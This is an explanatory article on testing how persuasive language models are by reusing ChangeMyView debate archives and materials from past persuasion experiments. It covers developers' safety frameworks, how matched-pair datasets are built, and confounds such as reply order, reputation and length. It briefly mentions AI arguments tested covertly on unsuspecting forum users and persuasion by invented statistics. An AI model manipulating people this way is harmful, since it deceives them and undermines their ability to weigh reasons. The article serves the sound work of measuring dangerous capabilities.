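# Using online debate forums and past persuasion experiments to test how persuasive AI is

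## What these tests measure and why they reuse old material

Tests of AI persuasiveness measure how well a language model, an AI system that responds to text with text, can change what people think or do. AI companies, universities and government institutes run these tests. In some, researchers write all the questions and recruit all the participants themselves. Others reuse arguments posted on a debate forum, or the messages, issue statements and results of earlier persuasion experiments.

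The most important forum for these tests is ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT, built a test from it and published a sample post claiming that "Shoes off should be the default when visiting a guest's house" (presumably meaning a host's house). The poster argued that taking shoes off is polite, that shoes carry dirt and germs, and that hosts feel uncomfortable having to ask.

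### Persuasion and two ways of measuring it

Researchers disagree about what counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the word to changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation, which works by deceiving them, separately. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes deception, relationship-building and capturing attention. Simon's distinction is a good one, but most scores can't capture it, because a reader who doesn't check an invented statistic may find it just as convincing as a true one. The tests therefore fit a neutral definition, in which persuasion means changing a person's attitudes, beliefs or actions by communicating with them, whether or not the means are fair.

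Suppose a woman who agrees with the shoe post reads a reply arguing that a shoes-off rule embarrasses guests who have bad feet or wear orthopaedic shoes. She thinks this is a good point and rates its persuasiveness 4 out of 5. However, she rates her agreement with the rule at 85 on a scale from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the reply. Its perceived persuasiveness (a reader's judgement of how persuasive an argument is) was high, but the attitude change (the shift in her own stated view) was zero. The reverse can also happen. She might call a reply weak, then notice a week later that she no longer minds guests wearing shoes indoors.

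The two measures require different set-ups. To measure perceived persuasiveness, evaluators pay raters to judge arguments, and the raters' own opinions are not part of the result. To measure attitude change, evaluators need participants whose own views they can measure, and usually a control group that does not receive the argument, because people's answers also change for other reasons. If agreement falls from 85 to 77 among those who read a reply and from 85 to 84 in the control group, the estimated effect of the reply is 8 − 1 = 7 points.

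Simon reports that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere measured attitude change in more than 42,000 people in the UK who discussed political topics with 19 language models. Their attitudes ended up around 10 points away from those of a control group on a 100-point scale. Google DeepMind (2026) also measures attitudes before and after, randomly assigns participants to groups with and without AI, and adds a step to measure what people do.

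### Why developers and governments test persuasion

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could lead to serious harm. The evaluator works out how the harm might happen, decides what abilities a model would need to cause it, and tests for those abilities, ideally before release. Google runs "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close a model is to a threshold set in advance. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company also sets alert levels to flag that a model may cross the threshold before the next full assessment.

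These tests measure the most a model can do, which may be well above what it does in everyday use. For the abilities it tracks, OpenAI therefore tests with the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because someone may later find a way to get better performance from the same model.

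The feared harms of AI persuasion are familiar ones that AI could make cheaper to carry out. Simon lists politicians swaying votes, scams, cult recruitment and bad health decisions. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whose estimate Simon cites, put the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is real but not dramatic, and Simon doubts that AI persuasion will matter as much as some people claim, because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch places today's systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader, even though they have beaten professionals in narrow laboratory tasks. Testing is still worthwhile on either view if the worry is about where the ability is heading, because repeated measurements can track it before the harm appears.

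### Where persuasion stands in current safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion.

OpenAI used to give each major model a persuasion rating. In December 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium", on the strength of four kinds of test, one of them the ChangeMyView comparison. The revision of April 2025 ended this. OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and admits a capability to that list only if the risk meets five criteria:

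- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
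- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not go through the criteria one by one, but it pointed to its definition of severe harm. Persuasion arguably fits the last two criteria poorly as well, since propaganda is old and usually works slowly. OpenAI also left persuasion off its second list, which covers abilities that need more research before it can track them. Instead, it handles these risks by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

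Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI would stop specifically evaluating persuasion, an area where its recent models had already risen to "medium". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. OpenAI similarly argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The framework may change again, as Constantin reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a model's hacking ability had prompted a rewrite. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still applying the framework and linking to the April 2025 revision.

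Five months after OpenAI dropped the subject, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which the April 2026 version keeps. A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in particular high-stakes settings, to the point where additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels the threshold exploratory and calls the research behind it nascent. It recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would build slowly and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, that slowness would count against tracking persuasion at all, whereas Google still tracks it but with lighter precautions. A Google representative quoted in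 Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) mentioned a new set of evaluations for this capability that includes human participants.

Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) agree to assess their most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these risks. A signatory therefore has to examine manipulation even if its own framework leaves persuasion out.

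The code does not prescribe a particular persuasion test, but several of its standards for evaluations apply to reused material. Its listed ways to show that a result is sound include keeping test data out of training and guarding against bias in human labelling, for instance by blinding, which here would mean not telling raters who wrote each text. Signatories must also be able to treat a result as a guide to behaviour outside the test. One way to support this is to document how the test differs from real conditions. Forum-based tests differ considerably from the harmful manipulation the code describes. That description emphasises exchanges of many turns and people who do not realise that anyone is influencing them, whereas a paid rater in a forum-based test may read a single reply and know that it is meant to persuade.

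### Why evaluators reuse old material

Evaluators reuse old material mainly to save money and time. Few teams can recruit 42,000 people whenever a new model appears, and new models appear often. OpenAI gives frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests that it can run on every major model, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check them. Persuasion is hard to test this way because the effect to be measured happens in somebody's head. Reusing old material is a compromise in which other people have already done part of the work and the evaluator pays only for the rest.

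Forum posts also supply topics that people actually argue about. An experimenter listing controversial issues would think of immigration and taxes long before shoes in the hallway. Posters give reasons for their views, so a model can respond to specific points. In the shoes example, it can dispute the claim about germs or suggest a way for hosts to avoid the awkward request.

Evaluators also need a human baseline, which is a set of human-written arguments to compare with the AI's. An average rating of 4 out of 5 for a model's arguments means little unless we know how the same raters would score people's arguments. Commissioning new ones costs money, and hired writers may not try very hard. On ChangeMyView, the challengers, who are users replying to change the poster's view, have already written arguments for their own reasons. Evaluators can use these replies as the baseline and reuse them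 for the next model.

Debate forums and past experiments can also provide a record of whether an argument worked, which most arguments on the internet lack. On ChangeMyView, the original poster marks a reply that changed their view, in whole or in part, with a "delta". Past experiments measured shifts in opinion. Evaluators can check predictions against either kind of record.

Evaluators who use an archive also don't need to test AI arguments on unsuspecting forum users, which researchers in Zurich did in an experiment that Linch discusses. But old material is easy to get because it is public, which also means a model's training data may include the same threads.

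### Three uses of old material

Some tests use archived posts as prompts and human replies as the baseline. The evaluator gives a model the shoe post and asks for a reply that would change the poster's mind. Raters then see the post with one reply, either the model's or a human challenger's, and score how persuasive it is. OpenAI used this design with a scale from 1 to 5. Evaluators can summarize the scores as a win probability, the chance that a randomly chosen AI argument is rated above a randomly chosen human one. The scores measure only perceived persuasiveness. The original poster never sees the AI's reply, so nobody learns whether it would have earned a delta.

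Recorded outcomes can serve as an answer key for testing AI judges, which are language models that assess arguments rather than write them. Suppose two challengers answered the shoe post and only one earned a delta, giving a matched pair of replies. The evaluator hides the delta and asks the AI judge which reply changed the poster's mind. The score is the share of pairs the judge gets right, and random guessing would score about 50%. The test measures how well a model recognises persuasion, so a model that scores well may still write dull arguments. It is useful because a trustworthy AI judge could replace human raters and grade thousands of new arguments in an afternoon. However, a correct answer may also come from outcome recall, where the model has memorised which reply earned the delta.

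Evaluators can show **stimuli from past experiments to new participants**. A stimulus is a message, issue statement or other item that experimenters show to participants. Suppose an earlier experiment asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that guests should take off their shoes, then showed some of them a human-written message against the idea. A later evaluator can reuse the statement and the message, recruit new participants, and randomly assign them to read the old message, a new one by an AI, or none. The result is attitude change in points on the scale, and no formula converts a win probability into such points. This is the most expensive of the three uses because the evaluator cannot use the old participants again and must recruit new ones. Reusing the items saves the work of writing and testing them, and the earlier results offer a second comparison, provided that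 opinion about shoes has not changed since.

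## How ChangeMyView discussions become a dataset

ChangeMyView opened in January 2013, and by April 2016 researchers had published a large dataset of its discussions. Other debate sites existed, but ChangeMyView's rules require people to write down what they believe, why they believe it and which reply changed their mind.

### The rules as a source of data

A discussion starts when someone posts an opinion and gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters, or roughly 90 words. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) explains that the poster must personally hold the view, be open to changing it and be willing to talk within three hours of posting. The minimum length gives researchers a record of the poster's reasons before anyone has argued with them. Without the three-hour rule, many good replies would go without a delta because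 the poster never read them.

ChangeMyView's rules also require each direct reply to dispute at least one aspect of the poster's view, however minor, or ask a clarifying question. A link without an argument is not enough. Researchers can therefore treat most direct replies as attempts to persuade, which they couldn't do on an ordinary forum, where many replies might be jokes or agreement.

A poster who awards a delta has to explain how and why the reply changed their view. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and publicly ranks users by how many they have earned. Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019), in *What Gets Echoed?*, collected about 36,000 of these explanations. In one discussion, a poster argued that most chart musicians are bad musicians because their songs are repetitive and generic. A challenger replied that people listen to music for different purposes, and that pop works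 well for dancing or as background at a party. The poster awarded a delta and admitted they had never looked at music that way. This explanation shows which point worked, but most persuasion datasets record only whether a reply succeeded.

Moderators also shape the record by removing comments. They removed 22,788 by hand between January 2015 and March 2018 (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*). They remove comments that are rude, fail to challenge the post or break Reddit's general rules, but not because of the opinion expressed. A notice replaces each removed comment on the public page, so someone who downloads the discussion later gets the notice instead of the argument. The archive is therefore more polite than the original discussion. Because removal often takes hours, it can also lack comments that the poster may have read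 and reacted to.

### The corpus of Tan and colleagues

Most later work draws on one corpus, or collection of texts, which Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) published with *Winning Arguments*. They gathered every discussion started between January 2013 and August 2015 whose original poster still had an account. They call each one a discussion tree because replies branch off from the post and from other replies. The average tree has 54 replies.

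| | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 January 2013 to 7 May 2015 | 8 May to 1 September 2015 |
| Discussion trees | 18,363 | 2,263 |
| Posts and replies | 1,114,533 | 145,733 |
| Original posters | 12,351 | 1,823 |
| Participants | 69,965 | 16,923 |
| Matched pairs | 3,456 | 807 |

The researchers looked for patterns in the training part and used the held-out part to check whether the patterns were real. They split the corpus by date because a random split could put discussions of the same news story in both parts, and a classifier could then score well by recognising the story. Splitting by date also tests whether patterns from 2013 and 2014 still hold in the summer of 2015. This worked well for the classifiers of 2016, which learned only from the training part. It doesn't offer the same protection with a current language model, because the model's training data may include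 both parts.

Tan and colleagues left out discussion trees whose original poster had deleted their account by the time of collection. Any user can award a delta, including a bystander, but the researchers count only those from the original poster. Reddit replaces the name of every deleted account with "[deleted]", so it is no longer clear which comments are the poster's. People may be more likely to delete an account after posting something embarrassing, in which case the corpus has too few embarrassing opinions, but researchers can't check this using the corpus alone.

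The corpus also covers a period when the forum was still changing. Some rules were added after the launch, and DeltaBot may not have been running in the first month.

*I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, is based on Tan's corpus, partly because the comments in it were written before 2016, too early for anyone to have used a language model to write them. The researchers merged the corpus's two parts into a set of 20,626 posts. After they removed deleted, missing and extremely short texts, 20,151 posts and 1,193,483 comments remained. Anyone who wants a purely human baseline from more recent discussions needs a way to exclude AI-written replies.

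### How to build a matched pair

Very few comments earn a delta. In 3,051 posts from the corpus, Dambanemuya and colleagues counted 3,098 persuasive comments out of 283,751, or about 1%. A classifier could be right 99% of the time by predicting that no comment is persuasive. Replies to different posts are also hard to compare, because a mediocre reply to an easy-going poster may earn a delta while an excellent reply to a stubborn one does not.

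Matched pairs deal with both problems. Tan and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. Take a discussion with at least ten challengers in which one of them earned a delta from the poster.
2. Drop challengers whose opening reply has fewer than 50 words, since these are often clarifying questions.
3. Require at least three unsuccessful lines of argument before the poster's last reply. This makes it likelier that the poster read some of the losing arguments.
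4. From the unsuccessful challengers, choose the one whose opening reply has the most similar wording to the winner's.
5. Delete the edits that authors marked in their texts, and replace quotations and links with placeholders.

For the fourth step they used Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of different words in the two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the", then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

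which is the number of words the replies share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose one reply has 60 different words, the other has 50, and they share 22. Together they contain 60 + 50 − 22 = 88 words, so the similarity is 22/88 = 0.25. Identical vocabularies would score 1.

One real pair concerns speed limits. The poster thought people should be allowed to drive at any speed they find comfortable, except in places such as school zones, as long as they are not reckless. The first challenger asked who decides what counts as reckless, how drivers would judge when to overtake, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash if each driver accused the other of recklessness. The second asked the poster to imagine everyone choosing their own speed. This challenger argued that someone doing 65 mph on a highway would come up behind a car doing 40 with barely any time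 to react, whereas speed limits let drivers know what to expect from each other.

The second challenger won the delta. Both replies address the same person's opinion and stated reasons, and both argue that a free choice of speed is unworkable. The comparison was meant to keep the content roughly constant so that differences in presentation would stand out. The content still differs somewhat here, since one reply is mostly about legal blame and the other about collisions. Two replies can share many words, especially ones like "speed" and "driving", and still make different points.

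Winning replies are also longer. Tan and colleagues wanted to control for length and topic but did not have enough data. In a pilot, annotators found pairs with similar wording easier to compare than pairs of similar length. The matching also does not control for who the challengers were or when they joined the discussion, although predicting the winner from order of arrival alone was correct for only 54.3% of the training pairs.

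The delta may also come after several exchanges, so Tan and colleagues defined two versions of the task. One uses only each challenger's opening reply, and the other uses everything the challenger wrote in that line of argument. In the first version, an opening reply can be labeled as successful even though a later reply earned the delta.

### What the first classifiers could predict

Tan and colleagues used the pairs to train logistic regression models, which add up weighted features of a text and convert the total into a probability. The baseline was a bag-of-words model, which uses the frequency of each word and ignores word order. Given only the opening replies, it picked the winner in 59.6% of the 807 held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model using features of the interplay between reply and post, mainly how much vocabulary they share, reached 65.1%. The researchers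 ran the held-out test only once, so they could not have kept adjusting the model to improve its score.

Winning replies tended to share fewer content words with the post than losing replies did, but more of the very common words. This fits the idea that it helps to raise something the poster had not considered. Dambanemuya and colleagues summarise the finding as high similarity predicting success, but for content words, low similarity predicted success. Winning replies also tended to include more links and calmer language. Tan and colleagues do not claim that any of these features caused the deltas.

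Length accounts for a worrying share of the accuracy. A model given only the number of words in each opening reply scored about 60%, as good as the bag of words. With the challenger's full text, word count reached 66% and the interplay features added about five points. To remove the effect of length, the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Word count then necessarily dropped to 50%, while the interplay features stayed about 14 points above that, so the overlap between reply and post helps prediction even when length is equal.

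The researchers also tried to predict from the post alone whether its author would award a delta to anyone. They used posts that had drawn at least ten challengers and at least one reply from the poster, which left 10,743 for training and 1,529 for the held-out test. About 70% of these posters were not persuaded, so a model could be about 70% accurate by always predicting that the poster would not be persuaded.

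They therefore reported the area under the curve (AUC), which this trick does not improve. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen persuadable poster higher than a randomly chosen poster who was not persuadable. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. (The win probability used to compare AI and human arguments is the same calculation applied to ratings.) The best AUC was only 0.54. In a pilot with pairs of posts, human annotators did no better than chance.

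A possible explanation is that open-mindedness depends more on the person than on the post. In *Exploiting Personal Characteristics of Debaters for Predicting Persuasiveness*, Al-Khatib, Völske and colleagues (2020) estimated posters' personality traits from the words they had previously used anywhere on Reddit. Using these traits alone, they reached an AUC of 0.64 on Tan's corpus and 0.62 on a larger one of their own. That is a clear improvement, but the method still ranks more than a third of such pairs wrongly and applies only to posters with enough history to analyse.

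### How later researchers select differently

Al-Khatib and colleagues' corpus, Webis-CMV-20, contains 65,169 discussion trees and runs to September 2017. Its download page, *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020), dates the forum's founding to 2005, eight years too early, and later papers have copied the error. More importantly, Webis-CMV-20 matches losing comments to winning ones by length, whereas Tan's corpus matches them by wording. Word count scored 66% on Tan's pairs but only 51.9% on these. The interplay features also fell, from 70% to 57.8%, even though they had held up when Tan and colleagues cut replies to equal length. The drop may therefore have other causes, such as the later discussions or the requirement that posters have a posting history. A score on "ChangeMyView pairs" means little unless we know how the researchers chose the losing replies.

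*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) starts from Tan's corpus but keeps only deltas that the poster gave directly to an opening reply, with no exchange in between. This leaves 2,262 posts and 3,016 pairs. The restriction avoids crediting an opening reply when a later one changed the poster's mind, which matters for any test that shows a model a single reply. However, it also excludes people who changed their minds gradually, so the sample leans towards views that one good reply could shift.

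Chen and colleagues also dropped the matching on wording and drew each losing reply at random from the same discussion. Their pairs can therefore differ in both topic and length, and reply length was the strongest positive predictor of a delta among the features they measured. An AI judge that simply favored longer replies would do better than chance on these pairs. A stricter test would use deltas awarded for a single reply and losing replies of similar length to the winning ones.

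*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) also uses Tan's corpus, but only exchanges between the poster and one commenter on topics where values are likely to matter. The two can reply to each other several times, but nobody else joins in, so it is easier to tell whose arguments the poster was responding to.

The pairs can also be split into single replies. The data for *Persuasion Index* (2026) include 8,526 replies labelled delta or no delta, exactly twice the 4,263 pairs in Tan's training and held-out parts. A model then has to judge each reply without seeing the other one in the pair, and it can no longer rely on both having the same reader. Half of these replies earned a delta, compared with about 1% of comments in the discussions that Dambanemuya and colleagues counted, so a model that does well on this sample could still wrongly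 predict a delta for many comments on the forum itself. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, keep the pairs together because their method compares replies. They ask a language model to describe how two replies differ, then use statistics to find which differences go with success.

Other filters concern the people and topics. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) aims to tailor predictions to individual posters, so its dataset includes only posters with at least 15 earlier posts or comments, which excludes newcomers. Each discussion also had to contain both a successful and an unsuccessful comment, which excludes posters whom nobody persuaded. Only 1,676 posts from 1,326 users passed.

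For *Have You Been Convinced?*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) searched Webis-CMV-20 for long threads about health, migration, climate and European integration. They found 1,822, of which 327 had a delta, and sampled 250 with a delta and 250 without. Unlike threads with a delta, those without one have no natural end, so the researchers cut very long ones at the comment containing the 500th sentence. The threads without a delta still average 108 sentences, compared with 78 for the others. A model could therefore use length, rather than the arguments, to predict whether a thread has a delta.

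The filters also change how persuadable people appear to be. About 18% of Bhargava and colleagues' long threads contain a delta, compared with about 30% of the busy discussions in Tan's corpus. In the 3,051-post part, Dambanemuya and colleagues found that 57% of posters changed their view. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) uses the same part. These figures do not all count the same thing, since a thread may be only one branch of a discussion, and none of them establishes how often people change their minds in general, or even on the forum.

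ArgCMV is a ChangeMyView dataset for testing how well models summarise arguments, rather than for studying persuasion. To build it, Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025) collected discussions from 2020 and kept only branches in which the poster and one other user talked to each other. The dataset has 12,262 arguments on 3,131 topics. Its labels are key points, short summaries that language models extracted and the researchers checked in a sample of 300 arguments. The labels do not record whether anyone changed their mind, so ArgCMV can supply topics and human arguments for a persuasion test but cannot show which arguments persuaded people. Gurjar and colleagues also count everything the poster writes as an argument for the original view, which would include a comment conceding the point.

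New collections may become harder to make. Reddit announced in September 2026 that in November it would close its public API, the interface programs use to download posts.

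## What a delta shows and what it leaves out

A reply may earn a delta because its argument was persuasive, but also because it came early or because its author was known for winning debates. Influences like these last two are confounds, which affect whether a reply earns a delta without making its argument any better. Researchers often infer that arguments with a delta were more persuasive than those without one, and confounds make that inference less reliable.

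### What posters give deltas for

Views change by degrees, but a reply either has a delta or doesn't. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish between reversals, where the poster abandons the view; modifications, where they qualify it; and concessions, where they acknowledge a good point but keep the view. But in their statistical models, they count every delta as the same success.

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) describes a poster who thought the law should not treat massive companies and local businesses the same. Three replies earned deltas. One said it would be hard to define "large" and "small" clearly, another that the law already treated them differently, and a third that the change would probably hurt the people the poster wanted to help. The reply about harm gives a reason to drop the idea, but after the reply about definitions, the poster could still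 want the same law with better wording.

A delta also depends on the habits of the person who gives it. Since posters have to show that they are open-minded, some may give a delta for a small point to avoid seeming stubborn. Others may change their minds a week later and never come back to say so. Freeborn and colleagues expect deltas to understate small changes overall, but they have not measured how many go unreported.

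One remedy is to sort deltas by how much the poster's view changed, using the explanations that posters have to write. The sorting is only as accurate as those explanations, and it still misses changes that nobody reported.

A delta can also go to the wrong comment. Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, point out that a poster may read a reply, remain unconvinced, talk to other people, and then go back and give the original reply a delta. They therefore reconstruct the order in which the poster read the comments, assuming that anyone who writes a comment has read everything above it in that line of discussion, and credit the delta to the last comment the poster had read before giving it. The reading order is still a guess, and if several comments contributed, crediting only the last one is also wrong.

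### Who posts

People post on ChangeMyView because they accept that they may be wrong. An argument that works on them might fail on someone who never asked to hear it. Even these volunteers usually keep their views. Manzoor (2020) reported in the talk *Equitable Persuasion in Incentivized Deliberation* that posters gave a delta on 23.5% of 91,730 opinions posted between 2013 and 2019.

Persuasion also depends on the topic. Tan and colleagues found that posters were easiest to persuade about subjects like food and books, and hardest to persuade about government and about sex and body weight. Freeborn and colleagues note that the forum has relatively few posts on polarising political topics or non-Western issues. A high success rate may therefore partly reflect easy subjects.

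Matched pairs compare replies to the same post, which removes differences between posters. But every poster in the archive volunteered to be argued with, and the archive has no comparison group of people who didn't.

### Early replies

In discussions with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. This early advantage also appeared among people taking part for the first time, so it doesn't seem to come only from experienced debaters watching the forum closely and replying first.

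Manzoor estimated the effect of position while adjusting for the challenger's reputation, past success rate and text. Arriving one standard deviation later (about 24 places) lowered the chance of success by 0.88 percentage points, a quarter of the average success rate of 3.5%.

Manzoor suggests that posters pay less attention as replies accumulate and that challengers run out of new things to say. A late challenger may argue a point very well and still earn no delta, because somebody else has already made it or because the poster has already changed their mind.

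Suppose 1,000 people each post that guests should take off their shoes, and each receives argument A as the first reply and argument B as the tenth. The arguments are equally persuasive, each changing the minds of 10% of the posters who still hold their original view when they read it.

| | Argument A (first) | Argument B (tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| Posters who receive it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posters who read it | 900 | 400 |
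| Readers whom another reply has already persuaded | 0 | 100 |
| Readers who still hold the view | 900 | 300 |
| Deltas | 90 | 30 |
| Delta rate | 9% | 3% |

Argument A looks three times as persuasive as the other. It won 90 of the 120 discussions where one of the two arguments won, so an AI judge could score 75% by always choosing the earlier reply. The real gap could be even wider, because people who are still unpersuaded after nine replies are probably more stubborn than average.

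Researchers can compare replies that arrived at similar times or adjust statistically for position. Order seems to be a small problem in Tan's matched pairs, where it predicts the winner only slightly better than chance. But two replies that arrived together may still not have been equally likely to earn a delta, because the poster may have opened only one.

### Why a reply without a delta may not have failed

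Most comments show no sign that the poster read them. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts. Posters gave deltas to 38,165 of these and answered another 504,550 without giving one. They never answered the remaining 85%, about 3.15 million comments. Posters may have read some of these, but the lack of a delta doesn't show that they considered and rejected every one. Many were presumably meant for other challengers.

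Other replies arrive after the poster has changed their mind. In discussions where this happened, Dambanemuya and colleagues counted an average of 58 replies before a delta and 34 after it, although the numbers varied greatly. More than a third of the replies therefore came after the poster had given up at least part of their original view.

A reply can also persuade someone other than the poster. Dambanemuya and colleagues found 776 comments that earned deltas from other challengers, about a quarter as many as earned them from posters. Tan and colleagues leave these deltas out, so a comment that changed another challenger's mind can appear in their data as a failure.

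Researchers often count a reply as a failure only if the poster answered it, as Jo and colleagues do, because an answer shows that the poster probably read the reply. But posters may prefer to answer replies that are interesting or easy to rebut. This rule also changes the apparent success rate, as do other decisions about what to count. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), for instance, gives a typical rate of 10–15%, far above the rate for all comments.

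| What counts as an attempt | Share that earned a delta | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply, with deltas from any user | about 1% | Na and DeDeo |
| Any comment on a social or political post | 1.0% | *The language of opinion change on social media* |
| A comment on those posts that the poster answered or gave a delta | 7.0% | *The language of opinion change on social media* |
| One challenger's debate with a poster | 3.5% | Manzoor |
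| A counterargument | 10–15% | *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* |

An AI system with a 5% success rate would look excellent beside some of these figures and poor beside others.

### Long exchanges

A challenger's chance of earning a delta rises at first with the number of replies to the poster, then falls sharply. Tan and colleagues counted each challenger's replies in exchanges with only the poster. Of the roughly 3,000 challengers who wrote five replies, one earned a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did.

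This doesn't show that persistence backfires, because a poster who is persuaded early gives a delta and the argument can end there. Exchanges that reach a fifth round are mostly ones where the first four didn't persuade the poster. The sudden drop from 3,000 exchanges to 129 is also odd, and may mean that the collected data is missing the ends of some long exchanges.

Other people's replies matter too. Posters were more likely to change their view when more challengers took part, although each extra challenger made less difference. But within a single line of argument, exchanges with one challenger succeeded more often than exchanges of the same length with several. Tan and colleagues suggest that a variety of arguments may help, while extra people arguing over the same point may add nothing or even disagree with each other.

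Researchers can avoid the problem by using only deltas that posters gave directly to an opening reply. But this excludes posters who gave a delta only later in the exchange, and they may be the most relevant ones for judging a chatbot that can talk for an hour.

### The challenger's reputation

ChangeMyView shows how many deltas a challenger has earned next to their username. A poster may take someone with 200 deltas more seriously than someone with none. But people with 200 deltas may also argue better, so we can't tell from their higher success rate how much displaying the number helps. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* treats the displayed count as a measure of expertise, which doesn't separate the challenger's skill from the effect of the number on the poster.

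In *Influence via Ethos*, Manzoor, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of a challenger's reputation from the effect of their argument's quality, using more than a million debates over seven years. They used each challenger's average position in the queue of replies in past discussions as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changed the challenger's reputation for reasons unrelated to the quality of their current argument.

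Suppose one challenger happened to reply early in past discussions and collected 30 deltas, while another, equally good, kept replying after many others had and collected 20. Both then reply to the same post with equally good arguments. If challengers like the first one win more often, the ten extra deltas are a plausible reason. The researchers made this comparison statistically across all the debates.

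It works only if past queue positions affect today's result through reputation alone. In a 2021 talk of the same name, Manzoor explained what could break this condition and how the study deals with it:

- People who used to reply early may also reply early today, so the study adjusts for their current position.
- Some people are better debaters, so it adjusts for the share of past posters they persuaded.
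- Some posts are easier to win, so it compares challengers who replied to the same post.
- Motivated people may both choose their moment and write better replies. The researchers use neural networks to estimate how much of a challenger's success, reputation and past position the text can predict, and then analyse what is left over.

They found that ten additional deltas raised the chance of success by 31% of the forum's average. Manzoor's earlier talk put that average at 3.5%, so the increase is about one percentage point. The estimate could be wrong if past position is linked to something that affects success but doesn't show in the text, such as how quickly a challenger answers follow-up questions.

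An experiment avoids most of these assumptions. *Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) reports one on 19,965 challengers who had at least one delta. With the moderators' consent, the researchers hid the delta counts of a randomly chosen half for about ten weeks. The forum's software restored a count whenever its owner earned a new delta, so the researchers ran their hiding program every minute.

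Hiding the counts made no detectable difference overall. About 95% of the challengers had fewer than ten deltas, and hiding their counts had little effect. But for the 844 challengers with 10 to 39 deltas, hiding the count raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, or 84%. For the 229 with 40 or more, it lowered the rate by 2.3 points, or 41%. The researchers think most posters see a modest count as a bad sign and a very high one as a good sign.

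These figures imply success rates of about 1.4% and 5.6% with the counts visible, and about 2.6% and 3.3% with them hidden. Hiding the counts shrinks the gap between the two groups from around four percentage points to less than one. This is a rough estimate, because the top group had only 229 people, but it suggests that much of that group's apparent advantage in skill may be an effect of the count shown beside each name.

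The effect also seems to depend on the length of the reply. Among challengers with at least 100 deltas, hiding the count hurt the wordiest quarter 6.45 points more than the briefest quarter. Posters may rely on reputation when a reply is tiring to read. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they randomised whether the counts were visible, but not how long the replies were.

Subtracting a fixed bonus for each delta could be the wrong way to correct for reputation, because in the experiment a visible delta count helped some people and hurt others. Comparing challengers with similar counts is safer, though a poster may still recognise a username from an earlier argument.

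### Length and missing text

Dambanemuya and colleagues found that challengers who earned a delta wrote an average of 441 words, compared with 305 for unsuccessful challengers who used similar vocabulary. A longer reply can include more separate points, and the poster needs to like only one of them.

Whether length is a confound depends on the research question. Researchers should count length as part of the message if they want to know which message changes minds, but they need to remove its influence if they want to know which reasoning is better. Cutting both replies to the same number of words does that, but it may also remove the paragraph that earned the delta. Matching replies of similar length keeps them whole, but it can force researchers to leave out long winning replies when no losing reply is as long.

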